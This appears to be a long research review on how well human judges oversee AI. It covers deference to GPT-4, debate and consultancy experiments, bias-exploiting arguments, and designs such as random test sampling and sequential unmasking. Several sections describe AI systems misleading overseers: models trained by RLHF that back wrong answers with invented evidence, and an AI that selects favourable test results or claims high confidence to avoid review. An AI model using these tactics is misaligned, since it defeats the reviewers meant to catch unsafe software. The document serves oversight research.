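Each participant worked through 48 two-choice questions over several weeks, covering contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave new probabilities. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without help from other AI systems, and updated their probabilities again.

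Half of the participants also received research guidelines, six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The guidelines did not help, as participants who had them were right 73% of the time and the others 74%. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time, so a judge who accepted every answer unread would have done as well as the participants, who spent 20 minutes on each.

The most worrying result is that participants became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after reading them, and more confident still after doing their own research. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias. Many participants took a lack of contradicting information as support for the AI. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

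This reasoning has some merit. Suppose that an AI is right 75% of the time, and that 20 minutes of research exposes a fifth of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. A judge who finds no error should raise their confidence in the answer from 75% to 79%, and a judge who finds one should lower it to zero. Across 100 wrong answers, 80 judgments would rise to 79% and 20 would fall to zero, so average confidence would fall from 75% to 63%.

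Whatever share of errors the research exposes, people who give their findings the right weight can't become more confident in wrong answers on average. The participants did become more confident, so they must have given too much weight to finding no errors, or looked mainly for evidence for the AI's answer. They still showed some discernment, because they moved further towards the AI's answer when it was right.

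The guidelines may have made this discernment slightly worse. Participants with guidelines moved as far towards wrong answers as those without, but less far towards right ones. One reason may be that the advice was poor. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. An AI that can't detect its own errors is unlikely to be good at directing people to them, and one that sought approval would have a reason to avoid doing so.

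In an earlier experiment, 192 people talked with a language model before answering. The model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for the people it assisted and 73% for people who first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. In the extended account of their work, Recchia and colleagues report that reading both sides improved accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. Reading both sides is the closest these experiments come to testing the strategy of considering the opposite, which had helped people evaluate studies of the death penalty.

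### Deferring to the model

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked with a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model did alone. The researchers suggested that cross-examining the model had helped participants.

Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a right answer. The pattern did not appear on questions about long stories. The link between longer conversations and wrong answers is weak evidence that cross-examination failed, since people probably ask more about harder questions.

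But the pattern fits a simpler strategy, in which people answer the questions they know and accept the model's answer to the rest. Suppose that a person knows the answer to 40% of four-choice questions and guesses the others, while the model is right about 65% of all questions, including those the person knows. The person alone would get 55% right. Together they would get

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.79

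or 79%, which is better than either, even though the person has not detected a single flaw in the model's reasoning. The whole gain comes from questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong. Once the model knows everything the person does, there is no gain left.

An oversight method should therefore do better than both an unassisted human and a human who simply accepts the AI's answers. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using an oversight protocol had outperformed human judges in open consultancy with a leading AI model.

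### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19 because people have views on it, whereas the judges of the short stories had no views about the plots. The researchers screened 650 people and selected 34 who accepted the scientific mainstream and 34 who were sceptical of it. These judges decided whether claims about the disease were true, with help from either one GPT-4o adviser or two that argued against each other.

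Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63% to 70%, with mainstream and sceptical judges each gaining about 7 points. Consultancy, which uses a single adviser, barely changed overall accuracy (61% to 60%), but mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 63% to 56% while sceptical judges' rose from 59% to 64%. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports an advantage of 4% to 10% for debate over consultancy.

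Advisers in consultancy persuade judges a lot, which the average does not show. Rahman and colleagues report session counts that can be used to separate the sessions in which the adviser was right from those in which it was wrong.

| | Before the consultation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who shared the adviser's position when it was right | 62% | 84% |
| Judges who shared the adviser's position when it was wrong | 39% | 63% |
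| d′ | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The adviser won over about as many judges when it was wrong as when it was right. Judges became slightly better at telling whether it was right, but much of the change was that they agreed with it more readily. They did respond to the quality of the arguments. Judges who initially disagreed with the adviser changed their minds 75% of the time when it was right and 51% when it was wrong.

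The second figure bears on the idea, from the chatbot experiments, that people resist an AI more easily when it contradicts them. These judges held a correct opinion, and half of them gave it up when the adviser contradicted it. Mainstream judges did so in about 60% of such sessions and sceptical judges in about 39%. The sceptical judges may also have been more sceptical of AI advice, but the experiment did not test this.

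Consultancy also made judges' confidence a poor guide to their accuracy. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a judge stated and the outcome, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, where they talked to a single adviser. They would have scored better in consultancies by always saying 50%.

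### Two studies from October 2026

Two larger studies with newer material appeared in October 2026, and their titles seem to contradict each other. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) analyses verdicts from 369 of a planned 400 people.

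Carro and colleagues wrote questions about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief, for instance that such aircraft never existed. Judges chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. When a consultancy with the same model replaced the debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

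The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. The judges started almost 9 points below 50%, so their accuracy would have risen by that much even if the debate had merely confused them into guessing. Their final accuracy of 57.6%, based on about 92 people, is not clearly better than guessing. The debate and consultancy groups also started at different levels of accuracy, which exaggerates the contrast between them. The debates did correct some false beliefs, but it is harder to say how often they led people to the truth.

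Combining judges helped more. Letting groups vote raised accuracy from 43% to 63%, and giving more weight to confident judges raised it from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it. Confident judgments were more often correct. Across the debate and discussion experiments, 61% of the judgments made after a debate were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100.

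Liu and colleagues instead tested whether one side of a debate can win votes by the way it argues. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a particular weakness in human judgment and left the other side unchanged. The rewritten side was right in some debates and wrong in others. Each participant judged one debate.

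Across all the rewritten debates, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (interval 2.9 to 14.2). This shift is measured against a debate in which neither side has an advantage, so rewriting the other side instead would change the verdicts by about 17 points.

| What the rewriting exploited | Shift towards the rewritten side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on information that comes early | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
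| Failure to notice logical fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Respect for technical jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Preference for longer arguments | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

None of the four shifts is statistically significant individually, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The study therefore shows that slanted argument works in a debate, but not which kind works best, so it would be a mistake to warn judges only about length. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so some of their effect may have come from judges responding sensibly to that reason.

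The researchers kept only the rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six language models and changed no model's verdict in the opposite direction, so the debates were not a random sample of slanted arguments. An AI trained to win would make a similar selection, but an AI that just happened to write wordy or technical prose might have less influence.

Speaking order appeared to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Khan and colleagues had found that reading order had little effect on human judges. Their debaters wrote simultaneously, whereas the detective debaters took turns. Each detective story also had a fixed speaking order, and there were only four stories, so some of the 22-point gap may come from differences between the stories.

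### How both results can be true

Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate in which neither debater was told to exploit a bias. Liu and colleagues compared debates with and without a slant, but did not measure what the judges would have thought with no debate. A debate can improve judgments on average and still give an advantage to the side that argues more manipulatively.

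The two effects are also close enough in size that neither makes the other irrelevant. If only the false answer benefited from a slant worth 8.6 points, the slant would cancel about half of the 16-point gain that the other team found. The tasks differ too much to treat this as a prediction.

Slanted arguments would be a bigger problem for debate if training rewarded them. If two debaters are otherwise evenly matched, and one argues in a way that wins 58.6% of verdicts instead of 50%, training over many thousands of debates would steadily reward that way of arguing, whichever answer is true. If both debaters learn to do it, the advantage might cancel out, or the judge might end up with two misleading arguments instead of one. The study slanted only one side at a time, so it doesn't show which would happen.

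Judges of the short stories got 84% to 88% of debates right, while accuracy after a debate in the two newer studies was not much above 50%. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this gap. The story debaters could show the judge verified quotations that settled the question, and their judges had practised and received feedback. The detective judges had one practice round, and the innocent suspect in each story was the one earlier readers had most often suspected. Participants who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This suggests that debates work better when the judge has firm evidence to check, though people may also mention physical evidence more often when it is clear.

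### Length, formatting and tone

Most human judgments that shape AI systems are ratings of single answers or choices between two, without any debate. Style affects these judgments too. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous AI answers. Longer answers won more often, and length mattered much more than headings, lists or bold type. When they adjusted for style, some models' rankings changed noticeably.

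The effect of tone on raters is harder to defend than the effect of length, since a longer answer can be better because it contains more. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write answers that were more or less assertive, and found that assertiveness distorted how many factual errors people noticed. Inferring accuracy from confidence works fairly well with honest people but badly with a system that can easily adopt any tone.

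From debate transcripts, Michael and colleagues attributed only 8% of wrong decisions to rhetoric and style. However, a judge influenced by style may cite the evidence to explain the decision, so reading transcripts and explanations will tend to miss such cases. Khan and colleagues tried short and long arguments with human judges, and debate accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% in all their experiments with GPT-4 models. But both debaters wrote at the same length, so neither could gain by writing more. With language models as judges, longer arguments did win more often.

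In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models to earn human approval on reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks, then gave people a few minutes per item to judge whether the outputs were correct. Training made the outputs more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and by 18 for the programs.

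Nobody had told these models to deceive, but in training for the reading task they learned, among other things, to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. The safety reviewer's AI could learn to slant its files in the same way.

The result also qualifies the earlier finding that judges caught GPT-4 in 87% of its attempts to defend a wrong answer. GPT-4 had little training in deceiving judges, so a warned judge's success against it is weak evidence of how the same judge would do against a model whose training had removed the clumsy lies.

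### No randomised warnings

None of these experiments randomly assigned judges within the same protocol to receive a forewarning or no forewarning. Recchia and colleagues came closest, but they randomised the research guidelines and, in the earlier experiment, the arguments for both sides. Everyone in their main study read the same statement about the AI's reliability. Judges in consultancies all knew that the consultant might be wrong. So no residual effect can be calculated for a warning in consultancy, debate or assisted evaluation.

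In the detective study, Liu and colleagues mentioned bias only after the verdict, so as not to put people on guard. They then asked whether either side had seemed biased. Even when asked directly, only 30% correctly identified the rewritten side. Those 88 participants had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the slant may have helped them discount it, in which case a warning that made more people notice could reduce the effect. But they may instead have noticed the slant after rejecting the argument, because people find it easier to see bias in an argument they have already rejected.

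Researchers could easily build a randomised test on this study, because all 68 debates have been released. A random half of the judges would read a warning first. Since the slanted side is right in some debates and wrong in others, the results would show both whether the warning reduced the slant's influence and whether it made verdicts more accurate.

Such a test would have to be large. With 369 judges, the estimate of 8.6 points has a standard error of about 2.9. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a warning that halved the shift, researchers would need about 2,600 judges with the warning and 2,600 without it. If the warning removed the shift completely, they would still need about 650 in each group.

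## Oversight designs that rely less on the judge's vigilance

A company can protect its reviewers without waiting for such a trial by changing what they see, when they see it and how much depends on their answer. Some of these changes would help even a reviewer who had forgotten the warning.

### An opponent who knows what is missing

The five passed tests mislead the reviewer because nobody mentions the other fifteen. If the company gives a second AI all twenty results and rewards it whenever the reviewer rejects the software, that AI has an incentive to reveal every failure.

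*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) analyses when competition of this kind protects a judge. In its model, presenters can withhold facts but can't invent them, because the information they supply is verifiable. A sophisticated judge who knows what information exists and what the presenter wants may not need a competing presenter, because the judge can assume the worst about missing facts, which gives the presenter a reason to disclose them. Adding a competitor is not generally enough to protect a naive or poorly informed judge, but if the presenters' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the judge's need for knowledge and suspicion.

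*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) restates one version of the condition, that whatever the truth is, at least one presenter must want the judge to know it. A debate about the control software meets this condition. If the software is sound, the AI that wants approval gains by proving it, and if the software is unsound, the opponent gains by proving that.

Their own example shows how competition can fail. Two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more than 50% likely to work for them. Each company can either stay silent or let patients find out whether its drug works for them.

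| | Company 2 stays silent | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 stays silent | 25% and 25% | 40% and 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20% and 40% | 34% and 34% |

The cells show the share of patients who buy from company 1 and company 2. Both companies would sell more if both revealed the facts, but whatever one company does, the other sells more by staying silent. A company that reveals the facts loses the patients for whom its drug doesn't work, and many of them go to its rival. So both companies stay silent, and patients learn nothing. If each company could also publish facts about the other's drug, both would, and patients could learn everything.

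An opponent in a debate must therefore be able to open the first AI's records. If two AIs each wrote a program and each could disclose only tests of its own program, they would be in the same position as the drug companies. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that presenters speak at the same time and that nobody can bury the other side's facts under useless messages. But debaters can write too much, and they may well take turns, in which case each may keep quiet for fear of provoking further revelations.

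It also matters whether presenters can lie. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, had participants guess whether a hidden number was positive or negative. One adviser always wanted them to guess "positive" and another "negative". Both knew the number and could pay to misreport it, with bigger lies costing more. People who heard from both advisers decided no better than people who heard from one, and total spending on lies roughly doubled. Albertazzi and colleagues contrast this with a 2021 experiment by Sheth, in which senders could withhold information but not falsify it, and competition increased disclosure and left receivers better off.

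This suggests that a company should let debaters cite test results only through a system that checks them against the record, much as the debaters in the short-story experiments could show the judge verified quotations.

Even then, the judge may relax too much. *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition* (Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, 2025) reports experiments in which competing sellers disclosed more than a single seller did, but buyers became more naive, which offset the benefit. Describing the situation as competitive was enough to make buyers less sceptical. A reviewer who hears that a second AI is checking the first may likewise stop looking for gaps, and will be worse off if the second AI checks poorly.

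An opponent also offers little protection against a bias that both sides can exploit. If the judge favours longer arguments, the opponent could point this out, but might win more often by writing a longer one itself. The slanted arguments in the detective debates shifted verdicts even with an opponent present.

### Taking selection and layout away from the AI

The company could instead stop the AI from choosing the evidence. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, by Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, reports an experiment in which senders disclosed items from a larger pool of verifiable evidence. The senders' choice of items often distorted communication more than concealment did. Requiring the AI to show at least five results would therefore achieve little if the AI still picked them.

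If the software passed only eight of its twenty tests, the AI can still show the reviewer five passes. If the reviewer instead draws five tests at random from the log, the chance that all five are passes is only about 1 in 277. The reviewer can take such a sample at face value, without estimating how much to discount it for the AI's selection.

Random samples often miss rare faults, though. If the software failed one test out of twenty, a random draw of five will miss that failure 75% of the time. A full count includes every failure, and "8 of 20 passed" takes no longer to read than "96% success rate". The reviewer could see the count first and then draw a few tests to examine in detail.

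Both methods need a complete log, so the testing system should record every run automatically. An AI that can try the tests elsewhere first could log only the ones it expects the software to pass. Someone other than the AI should also choose at least some of the tests. Otherwise the AI can act like the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example and pick tests that even unsound software tends to pass, and the reviewer will learn very little from an accurate count of the results. Nobody seems to have run an oversight experiment comparing samples drawn by the judge with samples chosen by the AI, so the case for this design rests mostly on calculation.

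To limit format effects, the company can require a fixed template for every file, with the same table, order and length, and charts that start at zero. The AI then can't use layout to make weak software look better than its rivals. The template itself will still have some influence. If it always puts the success rate first, reviewers may judge everything slightly too favourably.

Showing both frames in words doesn't quite solve this, because the frame that comes first still has some influence. The company could use icon arrays instead or, if it prefers numbers, randomise which frame comes first. Randomising would still leave each reviewer somewhat influenced, but the errors would no longer all favour approval. It would help little with a decision that a single reviewer makes once.

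A template also has no box for dangers its designers did not foresee. The file therefore needs some free text, and if the AI writes that text, it regains part of the control that the template took away.

### Forming an opinion before the AI gives one

Psychologists call steps that interrupt a quick decision and make people think at the moment they decide "cognitive forcing". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but on a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

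Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away. Of three other groups, one had to decide before seeing them and could then change their answer, one had to wait 30 seconds to see them, and one had to click a button to see them. The table combines these three groups under "cognitive forcing".

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
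| Right ingredient, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient, meals the AI got wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When people saw the AI's suggestion immediately, its mistakes lowered their accuracy by 41 points compared with the group without AI. With cognitive forcing, the drop was 22 points. The residual effect is therefore about 0.54 (22/41), close to the residual effect for warnings about anchors.

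Cognitive forcing barely changed overall accuracy, which implies that people did around 5 points worse on the meals the AI got right. But they followed wrong suggestions 16 points less often, so they seem to have become better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, as well as less reliant on the AI.

The three forcing steps did not differ detectably, so the experiment doesn't show that recording an opinion first works better than waiting half a minute.

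People tended to trust and like the AI more in the designs where they did worse when it was wrong. A company that chose its review software based on reviewers' preferences might well pick the most dangerous version. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing clearly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, but not the others, on the strictest measure, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement. Both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient.

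Forensic scientists have dealt with this problem for longer. *Biased and Biasing* describes the case of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whom the FBI wrongly linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint. It reports that the investigation of the error pointed to circular reasoning, in which examiners work backwards from the suspect's print to the one from the scene. Software output can also distort perception. In the experiment in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people thought a face looked more like a criminal's if the software had supposedly given it a high similarity score, although the scores were random.

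Sequential unmasking deals with this by controlling the order in which examiners see information. An examiner first analyses and documents the trace from the crime scene and only then sees the suspect's sample. Under the original version, examiners could revise their first analysis as often as they liked if they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015) point out in *Context Management Toolbox* that documenting a biased change makes it visible but doesn't prevent it.

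Their stricter version, linear sequential unmasking, has examiners record how confident they are in each part of the first analysis. They may then revise tentative judgments with few restrictions, but the rules either forbid changes to confident ones or require an independent review of them. A laboratory could also cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to their first analysis but not delete from it.

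A later extension covers other kinds of expert work and, according to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, has experts start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information. The review *Decision-making at the crime scene* finds it unclear how crime scene investigators could follow this order in practice. Experts may also not want it. *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* reports a survey of 403 forensic examiners in 21 countries, in which most thought they were immune to bias or could reduce it by willpower, and fewer than half supported blind testing.

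The safety reviewer could follow the same procedure by examining the raw test log, writing down a probability that the software is safe, and only then opening the AI's summary. If the reviewer was confident in an initial estimate of 30% but raised it to 90% after reading the summary, a colleague who had not read the summary would look at the case.

This protects the reviewer only if the AI did not choose what they see first. A suspect does not choose which fingerprint the examiner sees, but the AI chose the five passed tests, so they are slanted in whatever order the reviewer reads them. The reviewer must also know enough to form an opinion without help. Recchia and colleagues' participants recorded a probability before they read GPT-4's answer, yet they still became more confident in its wrong answers. That experiment did not restrict revisions, so it does not show whether Dror and colleagues'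 rules would have helped.

### Raw evidence or a verdict

If reviewers do need help from an AI, the company can choose what form it takes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared nine forms at Google DeepMind. People judged whether sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model, were factually accurate. A separate fact-checking AI searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Each group of about 72 people saw different parts of this output.

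The comparison focused on 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker had low confidence. Its verdicts on these were right about 60% of the time, less often than those of people working alone. The table splits people's accuracy by whether the AI's verdict was right, including for groups that never saw it.

| What people saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
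| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Only search results with quotations significantly improved accuracy overall. The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Showing two opposing cases, as in a very short debate, had no detectable effect whether the AI was right or wrong, perhaps because people ignored both cases.

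Everyone who got help also got warnings. The interface cautioned in several places that "the summary and evidence could be misleading", and it described any verdict as a prediction that might be wrong. There was no unwarned group for comparison, so we don't know how much the warnings helped. People still relied too much on the verdicts, and changing what the AI showed helped where the warnings had not been enough.

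Jain and colleagues then accepted the AI's verdict on sentences where it was confident and left the rest to a majority vote of human raters. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. The combination was right on 89.3%, or 91.3% when the raters were given quotations. They chose the confidence cutoff that worked best on these same sentences, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with raters who had become more practised, unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made people less accurate than they were on their own.

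The design also depends on an honest assistant, because the AI selected the quotations, even though they were verbatim. This fact-checker had no stake in the answer, but an AI trying to get its own software approved could supply five genuine quotations that favour approval and omit the unfavourable ones. Removing its verdict would then do little good. It could also claim high confidence to keep the case away from human reviewers.

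Two follow-up projects tried other kinds of help on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took questions where GPT-5-mini was unsure and showed people its two most likely answers, with short explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The gain came mostly from people adopting correct suggestions, and they did not improve significantly when the model was wrong. Another method broke each question into smaller ones and passed the uncertain parts to people. It helped with some factual questions and long texts but did not help detect deception, possibly because the smaller questions were about what a conversation said rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

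The larger project, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting lies by AI systems and unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three people, working without help and deciding by vote, were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of the questions, however, the groups were right and the model was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78%.

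Help from the AI reduced this advantage. In one version, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, without its confidence scores. Their accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% for people without help. Accuracy fell similarly, from 36.2% to 21.8%, with a method that used Gemini to split up the task. In both cases people did better on questions that the model got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed and would not have revealed the problem. They also recognised fewer unsafe plans.

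Shi and colleagues stress that these comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. The random order and lack of confidence scores removed two obvious cues, but people still mostly failed to pick the right answer when the AI's favourite was wrong. On one set of questions about lying, they chose a correct lower-ranked candidate only 11% of the time.

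Asking the AI only when people are likely to need it isn't an easy solution either. The researchers tested 260 setups for a rule that chooses between the human's answer and the AI's. Even with the best rule for each setup, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than always using whichever source was better alone. For oversight, a company may therefore do better to collect some human judgments without AI help and keep them separate, so that it can at least see where they disagree with the AI.

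### Protocols that expect the judge to be wrong

All of these designs are meant to improve the judge's answers. Geoffrey Irving, a co-inventor of debate, has asked whether a protocol could instead tolerate some systematic errors. In a 2025 post for UK AISI, he models the judge as an oracle H that takes a question and returns an answer. Because people are inconsistent, the answer is a random draw from a distribution that depends on the question.

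In the procedure M(H), a verifier M breaks a large question into many smaller ones, puts them to a human H and combines the answers. Running it in full would take far too many human answers, so debate serves as a shortcut that examines only the disputed parts. M can average out H's random errors by repeating questions, but where H is systematically wrong, M must reach its conclusion through other questions.

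Irving's proposal rests on an assumption about the judge:

Pr(H is wrong about x) ≤ ε, for questions x drawn from a distribution μ

The judge is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Irving changes the rules of the debate to account for this. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may also mark questions that make up at most ε of the distribution and replace the judge's answers to them with any answers he chooses.

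If the judge is wrong on at most 1% of questions and ε is 1%, Bob can mark exactly those questions and correct the judge's answers. An argument that works only because of the judge's mistakes will then lose. But Bob can also mark questions that the judge answers correctly, so Alice needs some redundancy in her arguments. Suppose Alice has three arguments that the software is safe, each sufficient by itself. Each relies on a different type of question that makes up 0.5% of the distribution. Bob can overturn two of them, and the third wins the debate. With only two arguments, Alice would lose even if the software were safe and the judge had made no mistakes.

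Irving shows that with unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win exactly when some argument survives every such set of changes. The outcome with realistic debaters is less clear. Bob can't list every marked question because there are too many. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start, asking it whether it marks each question as it comes up, and resetting it every time. Researchers could use sample questions to check that the copy doesn't mark too many. However, the copy would have to anticipate much of the debate, which may be very hard.

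Choosing μ is a more basic difficulty. A judge may be right about 99% of the questions that reviewers normally face, but trained debaters could steer every debate into the remaining 1%. Developers can see which questions the debates produce, but they would still have to assume that the judge is nearly always right about those questions, which may be very strange.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, asked in the comments how anyone could set ε, since many of the questions have no known answers to check the judge against. The reply gave two options. Developers could have larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample of questions and compare the results with the judge's ordinary answers. This would reveal carelessness and ignorance, but not a bias that the experts share with the judge. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the system stops being useful,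 then lower it slightly. This gives roughly the largest ε at which the system is still useful, but if the judge's true error rate is higher, the guarantee doesn't hold. The reply says this option "isn't amazing".

The comments also give a pessimistic analogy, in which the judge is replaced by an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop, and Alice and Bob debate one particular program. The oracle's answers about related programs are a tiny fraction of all its possible answers, so Bob can overturn every one that matters. Alice could then win only with a proof that needed no oracle. If questions about the safety of one piece of software are similarly rare in μ, Bob could block nearly any case for approving it.

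A company can also tolerate errors by limiting the harm each one can do. In its sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for debate, UK AISI considers an AI that does research inside an offline data centre that the developer regularly resets. The argument still holds if the AI is wrong in a small share of cases, because it would take many bad actions together to cause a disaster. The safety case also excludes questions that involve value judgments. The safety reviewer's situation is different if a single wrong approval can cause an accident. The company could limit the harm from a wrong approval by releasing the software to a few sites first, under conditions where a fault would show up early and do little damage.

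### Testing the judges

Both Irving's ε and the choice among these designs depend on how often judges go wrong, which a company can measure using cases where it already knows the answer. It could take software with known faults and software with a long safe record, have an AI write persuasive files for both, and mix these into the reviewers' ordinary work. It could then calculate the reviewers' d′ and threshold from the shares of sound and unsound software they approve. If it added a warning to a random half of the files, it could also measure how the warning changes d′ and the threshold.

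Forensic scientists have a similar method, the filler-control procedure, in which an examiner compares the print from the crime scene with a line-up that includes prints known to come from other people. If the examiner picks one of those, the error is obvious to everyone. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* reports that such line-ups neutralised the influence of background information on novices who compared fingerprints. A reviewer could likewise receive the AI's file along with several for software known to be faulty, without knowing which was which.

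In a debate, the judge could rate each claim separately and state their confidence in each rating, so one debate would give many measurements. Comparing these confidence levels with the correct answers would show whether judges are less confident when they are wrong. Another AI could learn from these records which claims exploit a human bias, and flag or block them. It is far from certain that a model could recognise such claims in free-form argument, and each false alarm would flag or block a good point made by an honest debater.

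Measuring small error rates takes many planted cases. A reviewer who rejects all 60 of 60 unsafe programs could still have a true error rate of almost 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To lower that upper limit to 1%, the reviewer would have to reject about 300 unsafe programs without a miss.

Even a precise figure can mislead once an AI starts looking for the remaining errors. Suppose that each persuasive file for an unsafe program has a 2% chance of fooling the reviewer. An AI that writes n drafts and can tell which of them would succeed has a chance of

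1 − 0.98ⁿ

of finding at least one that works. That is 28% with 16 drafts, the number that Khan and colleagues' consultants used, and 87% with 100. This assumes that the drafts succeed or fail independently. If the 2% instead reflects a few programs whose faults the reviewer can't detect whatever the file contains, extra drafts gain nothing. The overall error rate is the same in both cases, so the company can't tell from it how much an AI could gain by searching.

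Training does a similar search without any deliberate drafting. If tested only on the original model's answers, Wen and colleagues' judges would have seemed much more reliable than they were after training taught the model to win approval.

The company should therefore use planted files written by an AI trained against the same reviewers, and replace them with new ones after each round of training. This test reveals only the weaknesses that this AI found. A more capable AI, or the same one with more time, may find others, so the company should treat the measured error rate as a minimum.
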